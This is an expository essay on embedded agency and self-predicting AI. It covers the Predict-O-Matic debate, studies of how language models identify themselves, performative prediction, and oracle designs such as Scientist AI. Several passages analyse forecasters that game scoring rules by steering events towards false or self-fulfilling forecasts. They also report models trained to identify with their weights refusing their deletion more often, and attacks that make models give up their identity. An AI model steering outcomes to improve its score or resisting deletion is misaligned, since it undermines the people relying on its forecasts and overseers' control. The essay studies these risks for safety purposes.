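Mutual cooperation in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who imagines defecting holds the other player's policy fixed. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for what happens. They prove that in repeated games, embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. They also require the agents to give every action a nonzero probability, which avoids dividing by zero when an agent considers an action it won't take.

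Cooperation between copies satisfies this definition if each copy believes that the other will cooperate exactly when it does. Permanent defection can also satisfy it. In a stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, each agent's expectations about moves it doesn't make come from a shared account of how the agents' policies are related. If all the agents start with the same mixture, their play in repeated games approaches an embedded equilibrium.

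An agent with no self-model could play exactly the same way. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that assigns probability α to the hypothesis that something in its environment copies its current move. Like an agent with a self-model, it defects for a while and then cooperates, but it cooperates because it falsely believes that this causes the other player to cooperate. Cooperation between copies is therefore weak evidence that the agents represent themselves.

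Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α by appealing to simplicity. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to describe the agent only once, so it can be roughly half as long as a program with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that under Solomonoff's weighting, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, whatever the programming language, and that this link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment. But the theorem sets no minimum for α in a particular game, and Leike and Hutter's results suggest that a badly chosen programming language could make α very small.

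### Beliefs that nothing corrects

In games with known rewards, an agent's beliefs can be wrong only about what other players would do. When the agent must also learn about its environment and rewards, almost any behaviour can be a subjective equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent that believes any departure from its routine would be a disaster never departs from it, so nothing it sees contradicts the belief.

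Agents that treat themselves as separate from the world can fall into this trap too, but an embedded agent can also fall into it by treating the mere fact that it did something unusual as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. The agent that takes $5 because it believes only a cosmic ray could make it take $10 makes the same mistake. Giving every action a positive probability doesn't prevent this.

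More exploration would help. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Versions of AIXI that explore enough eventually act optimally in every environment they consider possible, but they may destroy themselves while exploring. The guarantee still holds in that case, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything. Meulemans and colleagues leave safe exploration by embedded agents as an open problem.

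Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow a form of evidential decision theory. Whether this is a strength or a weakness is an older dispute. The researchers argue that an intervention makes sense only when the agent is outside the system it models. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so treating its choice as an intervention discards evidence about similar agents. They also see an advantage over functional decision theory, because their agents never have to suppose that a calculation came out differently. Instead, an agent that is unsure which program it is running can consider which programs would take the action.

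In an online discussion of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, one commenter described the theory as a rigorous, embedded version of evidential decision theory, and said it is not very close to updateless decision theory because its agents update on what they observe. If so, the agents presumably have the weakness that Soares and Fallenstein identified, and would pay the researcher who demands $100 million.

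### The distance from trained systems

Meulemans and colleagues think their agents resemble current AI models that predict a single stream of text, actions and observations. Many AI agents also share an underlying model, so they might be able to coordinate with little communication by expecting similar agents to behave similarly. The theorems don't show that they will. An embedded Bayesian agent starts with weights for all the universes in its class and updates them exactly, over one unbroken history. Developers instead train neural networks by gradually adjusting them on large collections of separate examples. It is an open question whether this training can produce similar foresight in a changing world.

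A real system would probably also lack the grain of truth, because a neural network can represent neither the ideal agents, which are uncomputable, nor the machines with oracles that their hypotheses include. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether predictions would get only slightly worse or fail badly when the condition almost holds. *From AGI to ASI* credits them with extending the theory to embedded agents and groups of agents, but adds that even the computable versions of AIXI remain impractical.

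The agents' ability to predict each other also depends on the oracle they share. Its answers already form a fixed point, so the agents don't have to reach one by reasoning about each other. Two AI systems from different companies would have no such oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how agents could predict each other consistently without one.

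## The Predict-O-Matic debate: would a trained predictor recognise itself?

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents never have to identify themselves in the world, because every universe they consider already has one stream of actions labelled as theirs. A machine that learns from ordinary records has no such label. In 2019 Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about such a machine, and its readers began to argue about whether the machine would ever work out which part of the world it was.

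The company in the story trains the Predict-O-Matic only to predict, by adjusting it a little after each error. Its staff come to suspect that it shapes events, because people act on its answers. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a line from the story: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise". A mathematician points out that the training only moves each answer towards what later happened, so the answers could settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, cycle between forecasts or drift indefinitely. An engineer thinks the machine might even increase prediction error. Demski wrote a story partly because he was unsure which of his characters was right.

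### One more object in the world

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the machine would not recognise itself by default. A learning algorithm that receives data about itself searches them for patterns as it would any other data. The machine's world model might come to include a device called the Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts usually come true, but it would treat this device like a stock exchange or a weather system. Maxwell calls such a machine a dualist, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. To change this, engineers would probably have to write special code, which Maxwell calls an "ego", to identify the device and treat it differently.

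Maxwell compares the machine to a student of neuroscience, who has a brain but still has to learn how brains work by observation.

Suppose the Predict-O-Matic has to forecast something that depends on its own next forecast. It would have to simulate itself in its world model, the simulated device would start a simulation of its own, and so on. Maxwell suggests that the software might stop this regress by substituting a rough summary, such as "this device's gloomy forecasts tend to come true". The machine can't use its actual answer because it hasn't finished computing it.

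### The argument from duplicated information

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that a dualist machine would be needlessly complex. Suppose its prediction machinery takes a million bits to specify, and its training data contain so many of its own forecasts that predicting the data well requires a detailed model of that machinery. A separate model would take roughly another million bits, while an instruction to reuse the existing machinery might take a hundred. Training tends to favour simple models, so Hubinger expects the machine to use the same machinery for both jobs. In his view, that sharing is the ego, and it requires no special code.

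Maxwell objected that there is nothing to share, because the data don't contain the machine's code. For example, the program zip can't compress its own source code to almost nothing just because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that the length of the model's description matters, not the length of the data's. Programmers wrote zip's compression method by hand, but for a neural network such as GPT-2, an early language model, they write only a general architecture, and training supplies everything about how the network makes its predictions.

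Hubinger is right about that, but his argument applies only when fitting the data requires a detailed self-model. If the machine only has to represent that "this device is right nine times in ten", the self-model takes a few bits and there is almost nothing to duplicate. Reusing machinery also saves storage but not time, and a network with a fixed number of layers cannot run all of them inside itself before it answers. It could reuse some parts, or spread the work over several steps, as a language model can when it writes out its reasoning.

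Maxwell had a better objection. He accepted that a network would easily learn to predict its own outputs, but denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity. Someone who sees a stapler can assume it works like every other stapler without concluding that only one stapler exists. Similarly, MuZero saves storage by using one policy for both players' moves, but this doesn't make it treat the opponent as itself. Sharing machinery can give a machine an accurate entry for "the Predict-O-Matic", just as the delivery robot's map can have an accurate entry for unit 4, but the machine still lacks the information that this entry describes the thing now doing the predicting.

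Hubinger still maintained that the pressure towards simplicity would rule out dualist models. But a machine does not need to represent which object it is to predict next week's rain. That information reduces its errors only when the outcome depends on the forecast it is about to give, and whether training rewards using it depends on where the training data come from.

### When forecasts change the training data

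Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that training keeps whatever reduces the machine's errors, whether or not the result is dualist. Suppose the company publishes each forecast, waits to see what happens and then scores the machine. A version that correctly allowed for the effects of its own forecasts would be right more often, so training would favour it. If the company instead trains the machine on a fixed set of old records, the machine's forecasts can't affect the outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably end up dualist.

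Maxwell replied that learning from the consequences of one's outputs sounded like reinforcement learning. He had meant supervised learning, in which a machine learns from fixed pairs of situations and outcomes. Finnveden thought a company could move from supervised to reinforcement learning without noticing, because staff who score forecasts as events happen may think of the outcomes as ordinary data.

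The training method also matters. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates each adjustment as though the machine's forecast could not have affected the outcome. If the machine predicts that a bank will fail and the bank does fail, the adjustment makes similar predictions more likely, without accounting for what would have happened after a reassuring forecast. Maxwell therefore doubted that gradient descent would anticipate the feedback, though he allowed that the machine might learn from records of its past forecasts to make more self-fulfilling ones. When Finnveden pointed out that gradient descent can also be used for reinforcement learning, Maxwell agreed and said he had been thinking about supervised learning.

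| How the machine learns | Maxwell expects | Hubinger expects | Finnveden expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From fixed records that hardly mention it | No special view of itself | No reason to model itself at all | A dualist machine |
| From fixed records full of its own forecasts | One more object, perhaps an unusually easy one to predict | Shared machinery, which the machine identifies with itself | A dualist machine |
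| From what happens after it publishes | Much the same under supervised learning, but not under reinforcement learning | Shared machinery, if the data force a self-model | A machine that allows for its own influence |

Demski took a position in between. He thought the Predict-O-Matic could learn to predict its own output well but imperfectly. If it began using those predictions to correct its forecasts, its habits would change, possibly too fast for it to learn them in detail, so it might never predict its output exactly.

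Demski also doubted there is a sharp line between a machine that searches for self-fulfilling forecasts and one that drifts into them. He imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, part of the process takes place inside the machine.

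A commenter called Bunthut showed that a machine could deliberately shape events without recognising itself. Suppose it models "the metal box on your desk" as always giving whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. You ask the machine how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well you protect them, which depends on the box's forecast. The machine predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because people who distrust their digital records buy paper and paperclips. That probability is then the correct answer, so the machine gives it. The machine is in fact the box, but its reasoning doesn't depend on recognising this. Its crude theory of the box is accurate because the machine acts on it.

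Vanessa Kosoy described an even simpler predictor that settles on a self-fulfilling forecast even though it assumes its forecasts affect nothing. The staff in Demski's story could therefore be right to worry about the machine's influence even if Maxwell is right about its self-model.

### Which model do language models think they are?

Language models are a partial test of the dispute. Their training data describe language models at length, so some representation of what a language model is must help them predict the text. But people wrote most of that text before the model being trained existed, so it describes earlier models. Developers then train the model to answer as a named assistant and use reinforcement learning to improve its work on difficult tasks.

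For several years, researchers have tested what models know about themselves. *Me, Myself, and AI* introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, with more than 13,000 questions that test, among other things, whether models know that they are language models and can act on that knowledge. More recently, researchers have tested whether a model knows which language model it is.

Variengien (2026) asked the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, "Which AI model do you think you are?", in a set of quick experiments published on 5 December as *LLMs don't know who they are*. Variengien left out the system prompt, the hidden instructions that give a model the answer in an ordinary chat. The models could give several guesses, each with a probability, and the probabilities didn't have to add up to one. The models identified with the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but could not identify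 their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, or their tier within the family, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

Variengien also asked the models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale of general ability, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is much stronger. Variengien then let the models use the web and write and run code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model found its knowledge cutoff and inferred that it must have been released later.

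Maxwell had this kind of inference in mind. The model works out who it is much as Rudolf Lingens, lost in his library, might work out the year from the newest book on the shelves. The low estimates also fit Maxwell's view, because a model that judges itself by what people have written about language models will be using descriptions of older, weaker ones. Variengien suggests a similar explanation, that outside evidence may shape these self-models more than the models' own behaviour does.

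The models' failure to learn from testing themselves is a problem for every side of the debate. Maxwell expected a machine to learn about itself by observation, as it learns about anything else, but these models made little use of the fresh observations they had. Hubinger's argument suggests that a model's estimate of its abilities draws on the machinery that produces them, in which case Fable's and Haiku's estimates should have been further apart. The models had also been through millions of episodes of reinforcement learning on very hard tasks, apparently without forming an accurate idea of how capable they had become. This limits Finnveden's argument more than it contradicts it, because training favours self-knowledge that raises the score, and a model can get full marks for a piece of software without knowing its own name or how it ranks among other models.

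Larger surveys show that models get even their family name wrong more often than Variengien's results suggest. *who do llms self identify as* asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages. Each question was asked five times in each language without a system prompt, giving 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. The error rate across all models was about 8%, so a minority of models produced most of the errors.

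Some of those errors were very consistent. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 models gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names covered more than a dozen identities. Claude Opus 4.8 made mistakes only in Chinese. In an earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also went wrong in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in answer to one question and DeepSeek in answer to another. A network has the same weights whatever language the question is in, so if a model's answer came from recognising its own machinery, it should not change with the language.

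More likely, a model infers its name from what assistants are usually called in text like its current context. For a while after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it, because the typical assistant in the training data was ChatGPT. A commenter on the earlier survey says that models trained on text from before 2022, and given no name in later training, sometimes claim to be Siri or Alexa. Training on the outputs of another company's model can also transfer a name, which may explain why Kimi models so often call themselves Claude. When pressed about its identity in one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it "can't actually inspect my own source code or weights".

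Developers can make a model more consistent about its identity. *STEMMA* (2026) measured how often adversarial questioning made a model give up its identity. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The paper suggests stronger identity training as the likely cause but did not confirm it. A more consistent answer would show that a model has thoroughly learned a fact about itself, but people can learn their date of birth just as well without remembering the day they were born.

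These results count against the idea that a predictor automatically learns its own identity. They bear less on Hubinger's argument in its strict form, which claimed that a machine would understand its own way of predicting. A model could understand its own processing fully and still not know that its makers had decided to call it version 5.5.

Some AI researchers accept that language models get confused about their names but still describe them as self-predictors. To predict what a user will say, a model has to predict what the user expects of it, which requires some representation of itself. When the model works as an agent, its outputs affect its later inputs, so an accurate predictor should learn to foresee its own actions. On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, much as Joyce describes a person's beliefs about her own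 decisions. The argument is plausible, and wrong answers about version numbers don't refute it, because a system can foresee its next sentence without knowing its name. But the argument doesn't show how detailed the self-model has to be. Experiments in which models forecast their own behaviour test this more directly.

### Learning what "I" refers to

Maxwell thought a predictor would need special code to link an entry in its world model to the thing doing the predicting. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for something like this link in 25 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, from 14 developers. In 13 of the models, the internal representations marked the model's own message as distinct from the other text in a conversation, and the predicted next words varied with this mark, which Tran calls a "self-index".

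Nobody is known to have written code for such a mark, so its presence in 13 models is evidence against the strongest version of Maxwell's claim. Its absence in the other 12 shows that training a model to hold conversations doesn't guarantee that the mark will develop. The mark also falls short of full self-recognition because, as Tran notes, text that somebody else has put in the model's role may count as the model's own. Putting the mark on other text produces the confusion about sources that attackers exploit when they hide instructions for a model in a document.

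The formatting of a conversation also affects how models describe themselves. Chat software wraps each message in a template that shows who is speaking. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight small open models with and without this template. With it, the models produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases like "I feel". In three of the models, Maczan found a pattern of activity that controlled the disclaimers, and adding it brought them back without the template. The models' weights were the same throughout, so at least part of such a self-description comes from the format.

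Training can also easily change what a model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short questions and answers that gave "I" a particular meaning. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the process now running, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 dialogues, after removing from them anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

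Before this training, the models accepted an identical copy running elsewhere as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, the versions that identified with their weights did so in 70% of answers, those that identified with their preferences in 83%, and those that identified with the running process in none. When a maintainer proposed deleting every copy of the weights, the versions that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than models without this training. But these versions approved their shutdown in 74% of answers if an identical copy would take over the work, compared with 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model.

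*The Artificial Self* reports a similar effect from instructions alone, finding that telling a model to identify with something smaller or larger, such as its whole model family, can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. The paper calls current AI identities "incoherent and malleable".

Hao and Ho's result partly supports both sides of the 2019 dispute. Maxwell was right that a model's idea of itself comes from its data, since a few hundred pages of plain statements were enough to replace it. He was probably wrong that giving a system an ego would take special code, because ordinary training on text produced a self-conception that affected what the models chose to protect. Hubinger expected an ego to arise because using one set of machinery as both predictor and self-model is simpler than using two. If that had already tied "I" firmly to the machinery in these models,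 it should have been harder to attach "I" to a goal or a family of models with 1,200 dialogues.

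## A forecaster whose forecasts change what happens

People react to a forecast whether or not the forecaster knows that the forecast is its own. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the doubt that public forecasts of human affairs can be correct to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a newspaper announces 60%, some supporters decide they don't need to vote, and the candidate gets 46%. If the newspaper allows for this and announces 46%, worried supporters turn out and the candidate gets about 52%, so each correction seems to require another.

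In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be correct even when it changes the outcome. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both papers rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. When the forecast is a single number, such as a vote share P, let R(P) be the share that results from announcing it. The result can't be below an announced 0% or above an announced 100%, so if R has no jumps, the result must equal the forecast for at least one value of P. In the election, suppose R(P) = 0.7 − 0.4P. Announcing 50% then produces 50%, although 60% would have been correct if the newspaper had kept its forecast private. No announced forecast can be correct for the box with the red and green lights, because its reaction jumps from one colour to the other.

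Grunberg and Modigliani applied the argument to commodity prices, which depend on what suppliers expect, and Simon applied it to election polls. They showed that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the entire reaction to the forecast, including how much people will believe it, and that each level of belief has its own correct forecast.

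Palacio-Vera's own model has two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like customers in a bank run. If a large share of the group are hermits and people learn from their errors, the group settles on an outcome that a forecaster can publicly predict without knowing how much people believe forecasts. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes a public forecast, that forecast can come true even where no private forecast would have been correct.

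### Several forecasts that would all come true

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning in 2020, for models whose use changes the data they have to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply the idea to forecasts in probabilities. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces the probability p, the chance of a run becomes

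p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so any of these forecasts is accurate if announced. An AI could honestly announce either 10% or 90%, but the bank is much more likely to survive if it announces 10%.

Suppose the AI replaces each forecast with the probability that the forecast produced. A forecast that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and eventually settles at 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and eventually settles at 90%. This can happen without the AI recognising itself. John Maxwell later described how the Predict-O-Matic's operators could cause such a drift by asking the same question repeatedly. Each time, the machine would treat its last forecast as another fact about the world and predict how people would respond to it, until the answer stopped changing. Two machines with no information about themselves could drift in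 the same way by reading each other's forecasts.

### Why rewarding accuracy can reward a false forecast

Drift at least ends in a forecast that is true. A forecaster that looks for the best score may not end there. Developers usually train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster that reports its real belief. One such rule is squared error. If the forecast is p and the event's true probability is q, the expected squared error is

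q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is one half. A forecaster with no influence on the event can reduce only the first term, so it does best by announcing q.

A forecaster who influences the event can also reduce the second term. Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the event's probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Then 0.5 is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces.

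| Announced p | Actual q | Error of the forecast | Unpredictability of the event | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score. A forecaster that announces 0 or 1 is wrong by ten percentage points but makes the event much easier to predict. A tiny change in the reaction decides which of the two scores better. If the reaction were 0.11 + 0.8p, the expected error would be 0.09 for announcing 1 and 0.11 for announcing 0. The forecaster would then announce 1, and the event would have a 91% chance instead of 11%.

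In the bank example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected error of 0.09. A forecast of 100% is false, since announcing it makes the chance of a run 94.6%, but its expected error is only 0.054, the lowest available. An AI that chose forecasts only for their accuracy would therefore announce that a run was certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule, there are public reactions under which the only true forecast doesn't get the best score, even if reactions must always dampen the forecaster's influence. They also show that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a forecast that gives every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1 will almost never be both true and the best-scoring one.

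They also limit how false the best-scoring forecast can be. Let L be the most that the actual probability can change for each unit of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

|p − q| ≤ L × |p − ½|

If L is less than 1, there is only one true forecast p\*, and

|p − p\*| ≤ L / (1 − L) × |p − ½|

Suppose the reaction is 0.24 + 0.2p, so L is 0.2 and the true forecast is 0.3. The best-scoring forecast is 0.233, which makes the actual probability 0.287. The error of 0.053 equals the first bound, and the distance of 0.067 from the true forecast equals the second. A forecaster with little influence therefore can't gain from a large exaggeration. With the stronger reaction in the table, the first bound is 0.4, though the actual error is 0.1, and the second bound is 2, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more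 than 1.

In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues drew reactions at random and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. On average, these forecasts were 0.100 away from the actual probabilities and 0.152 away from the true forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. The reactions were linear, so the figures are only a rough guide to other cases.

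For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes. But such rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents for precision near one half, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever accuracy had little effect on its score. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

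### Adjusting the forecast and not the world

The incentive to lie comes from choosing the forecast and its effect together. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore recommend methods that hold the event's probability fixed while they adjust the forecast. In the table's example, a forecaster that starts at 0 finds that the actual probability is 0.1 and changes its forecast to match. This raises the probability to 0.18, so the forecaster adjusts again. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.45.

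Ordinary gradient descent on each observed outcome works in much the same way, because it also ignores the forecast's effect on that outcome. A betting market's forecasts also end up close to a fixed point if no trader is large. Reinforcement learning on the score can bring back the incentive to steer events, and so can searching for the training method with the best total score, because both favour whatever scores well after people have reacted.

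The method may not converge. If announcing p makes the probability 1 − p, a forecaster that starts at 0.2 and adopts the actual probability each time will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Moving only halfway to the actual probability would take it to 0.5 in one step. When there are several true forecasts, the one the method reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting the forecaster choose, because no goal determines the result. However, the savings of the bank's customers would still depend on whether training happened to start above or below 60%.

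### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke, who studied AI systems that only answer questions, suggested asking about a world that the answer can't influence. The newspaper would ask how likely a bank run is if nobody reads the forecast. Developers could train a system to answer such questions by withholding a random sample of its answers and scoring it only on those, so that its published answers wouldn't affect its score. The question has one correct answer, and the system gains nothing by steering events.

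Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which anyone reading it knows is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer may be badly wrong about what will happen.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose an engineer asks how likely a dam is to fail if nobody reads the answer. She reads 90% and has the dam strengthened. The answer was correct for the situation she asked about, and it told her what she needed to know. But a trader who asks about tomorrow's share price needs to know the price after thousands of others have read the same answer and reacted. Even if nobody reads this system's forecast, forecasts from other systems may still affect what happens. Maxwell suggested telling the machine to assume that people will ignore those systems too, and then asking separately what would happen if people took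 a particular action.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig's proposal lets forecasts influence people, since people ask for forecasts to act on them. It aims to stop the system from choosing between several self-fulfilling forecasts, because a capable system might use that choice to steer events, perhaps towards a world that is easier to predict.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the system announced 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the actual chance of success would match the forecast. The match at 0.8 is unstable, because after a slightly lower forecast the chance drifts towards 0.1, and after a slightly higher one it drifts towards 0.9. If the system declines to answer, the chance is 0.4. By picking any single number, the system would be making a decision about the founder's future, so Heitzig has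 it report a set of probabilities.

The set should still be correct after people have read it. It isn't enough that the resulting chance of success lies somewhere in the set. The set containing only 0.1 meets this condition, as does the set containing only 0.9, so there is no single smallest set to report. "Anything from 0 to 1" also meets it and is useless. Heitzig adds that readers may narrow the set down and act on part of it, as an investor might read "0.1 to 0.4" and behave as if it were 0.3. Let f(C) be the chance of success after people act on the set C. A set is self-consistent in Heitzig's strong sense if

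C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }

A set C is self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that can result when people narrow it down to one of its parts. The empty set counts as a part and stands for declining to answer, so C always includes 0.4, the chance that results in that case. Adding numbers to C can only add to the possible reactions, so a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest self-consistent set, which the system reports.

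The system can build the set starting from an empty one. Declining to answer gives 0.40, so the system adds 0.40. Announcing 0.40 lowers the chance to 0.31, because a mediocre forecast discourages everyone. The system then has to consider every subset of 0.31 and 0.40. Announcing 0.31 alone gives 0.23, and announcing both numbers gives 0.27. Further rounds fill in everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and leave isolated points between there and 0.40. The numbers 0.8 and 0.9 never appear, because a process that starts at 0.4 doesn't cross 0.8.

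Heitzig offers two variants. If the system must also include every self-fulfilling number, it reports 0.1 to 0.9, which treats those numbers alike but gives the founder very little information. If the answer must be an unbroken interval, it is 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig proves that, under certain conditions, the interval runs between the chance when the system declines to answer and the self-fulfilling value that repeated questions would reach from there. One condition is that higher forecasts never lower the chance. Another is that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual numbers would provoke. The start-up example breaks the second condition, because ambiguity unsettles the founder, but the interval still has those endpoints.

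The interval depends heavily on the starting value. If the start-up had a 0.82 chance when the system declined to answer, the interval would be 0.82 to 0.9. The system has to estimate this value itself, along with people's reactions to many sets it will never publish. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate these reactions, since outcomes are observed only for the answer the system gives. A system that preferred one outcome could influence the answer through its estimates, even though it can't choose the rule. The proposal therefore needs an honest predictor to supply the estimates.

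### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the Scientist AI predictor. It should approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from neutral assumptions and updating on a fixed collection of records. The paper doesn't provide a finished training procedure.

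In the records, measurements, program outputs and proved theorems count as facts, and almost everything else counts as somebody's claim. For example, one record might be that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. This record is true even though the claim is false. When explaining why a source made a claim, the predictor must consider the possibility that the claim is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its author would, which can include imitating the author's aims or lies. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to treat such text as evidence about the author.

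One objection is that most records outside science are claims, so the predictor might get little practice in judging facts. One reply is that a single fact can explain many separate records, such as measurements, translations and statements by people who have never met, so a predictor that represents the fact can explain the records more compactly. Its proponents treat this as a premise to test. It is weakest where nobody has measured anything. If all the sources share the same mistake, "this is true" and "people say this" explain the records equally well.

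The predictor treats its published forecasts as interventions, as Ortega and colleagues proposed treating a system's own actions. It can therefore answer questions such as "What would the chance of a bank run be if the newspaper published 10%?" Publishing a forecast changes what the predictor expects to happen next but not what it believes about the past.

Most importantly, training never rewards a forecast for its consequences. The predictor may learn to forecast consequences, but developers must not choose between versions of it by how accurate each version's published forecasts turned out to be. That would favour versions that make the world easier to predict, as in the table of squared errors. Later events may be used only as new records in a separate training run. These restrictions are the reply to the worry that a system trained to reduce its errors will learn to control what it predicts.

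Bengio and colleagues express this requirement mathematically as a symmetry. Roughly, if two futures are interchangeable under the predictor's starting assumptions, swapping them must make no difference to training. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts can influence which way it moves. Swapping up and down leaves the problem the same, so a predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from above and below, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It could still steer the number to zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the requirement by watching a system's answers.

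A separate program, not the predictor, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that the predictor would still give if it were published. If there are several, the program chooses between them by written criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can publish the forecast that comes closest. Heitzig suggests the smallest self-consistent set as a criterion for this step, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which outcomes are harmful.

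In the start-up example, much depends on the method. The last column follows from Heitzig's formulas for how the founder and her investors react.

| Method | Answer the founder reads | Chance of success after she reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer | 0.4 | 31% |
| Heitzig's smallest set, as an interval | 0.1 to 0.4 | 22% |
| Scientist AI, if failure counts as the harm to avoid | 0.9 | 90% |

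The first two methods don't deliberately steer the founder, but both leave her worse off than if the system had declined to answer. The third gives her a true forecast and a good chance of success, but only because someone decided that failure was the harm to avoid.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before the program publishes a forecast, the predictor estimates how publishing it would change the probability of some specified harm, compared with publishing nothing. It measures the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the increase reaches a threshold, the program withholds the forecast. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold a forecast that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70, but publish one that raised the risk from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41. The same threshold can therefore block a small rise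 in the probability of a rare disaster and allow a much larger rise in the probability of a harm that is already likely. The rule also treats withholding a forecast as the cautious option, which would be wrong for a flood forecast.

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get dangerous forecasts past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. They prove that at every stage of training

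probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

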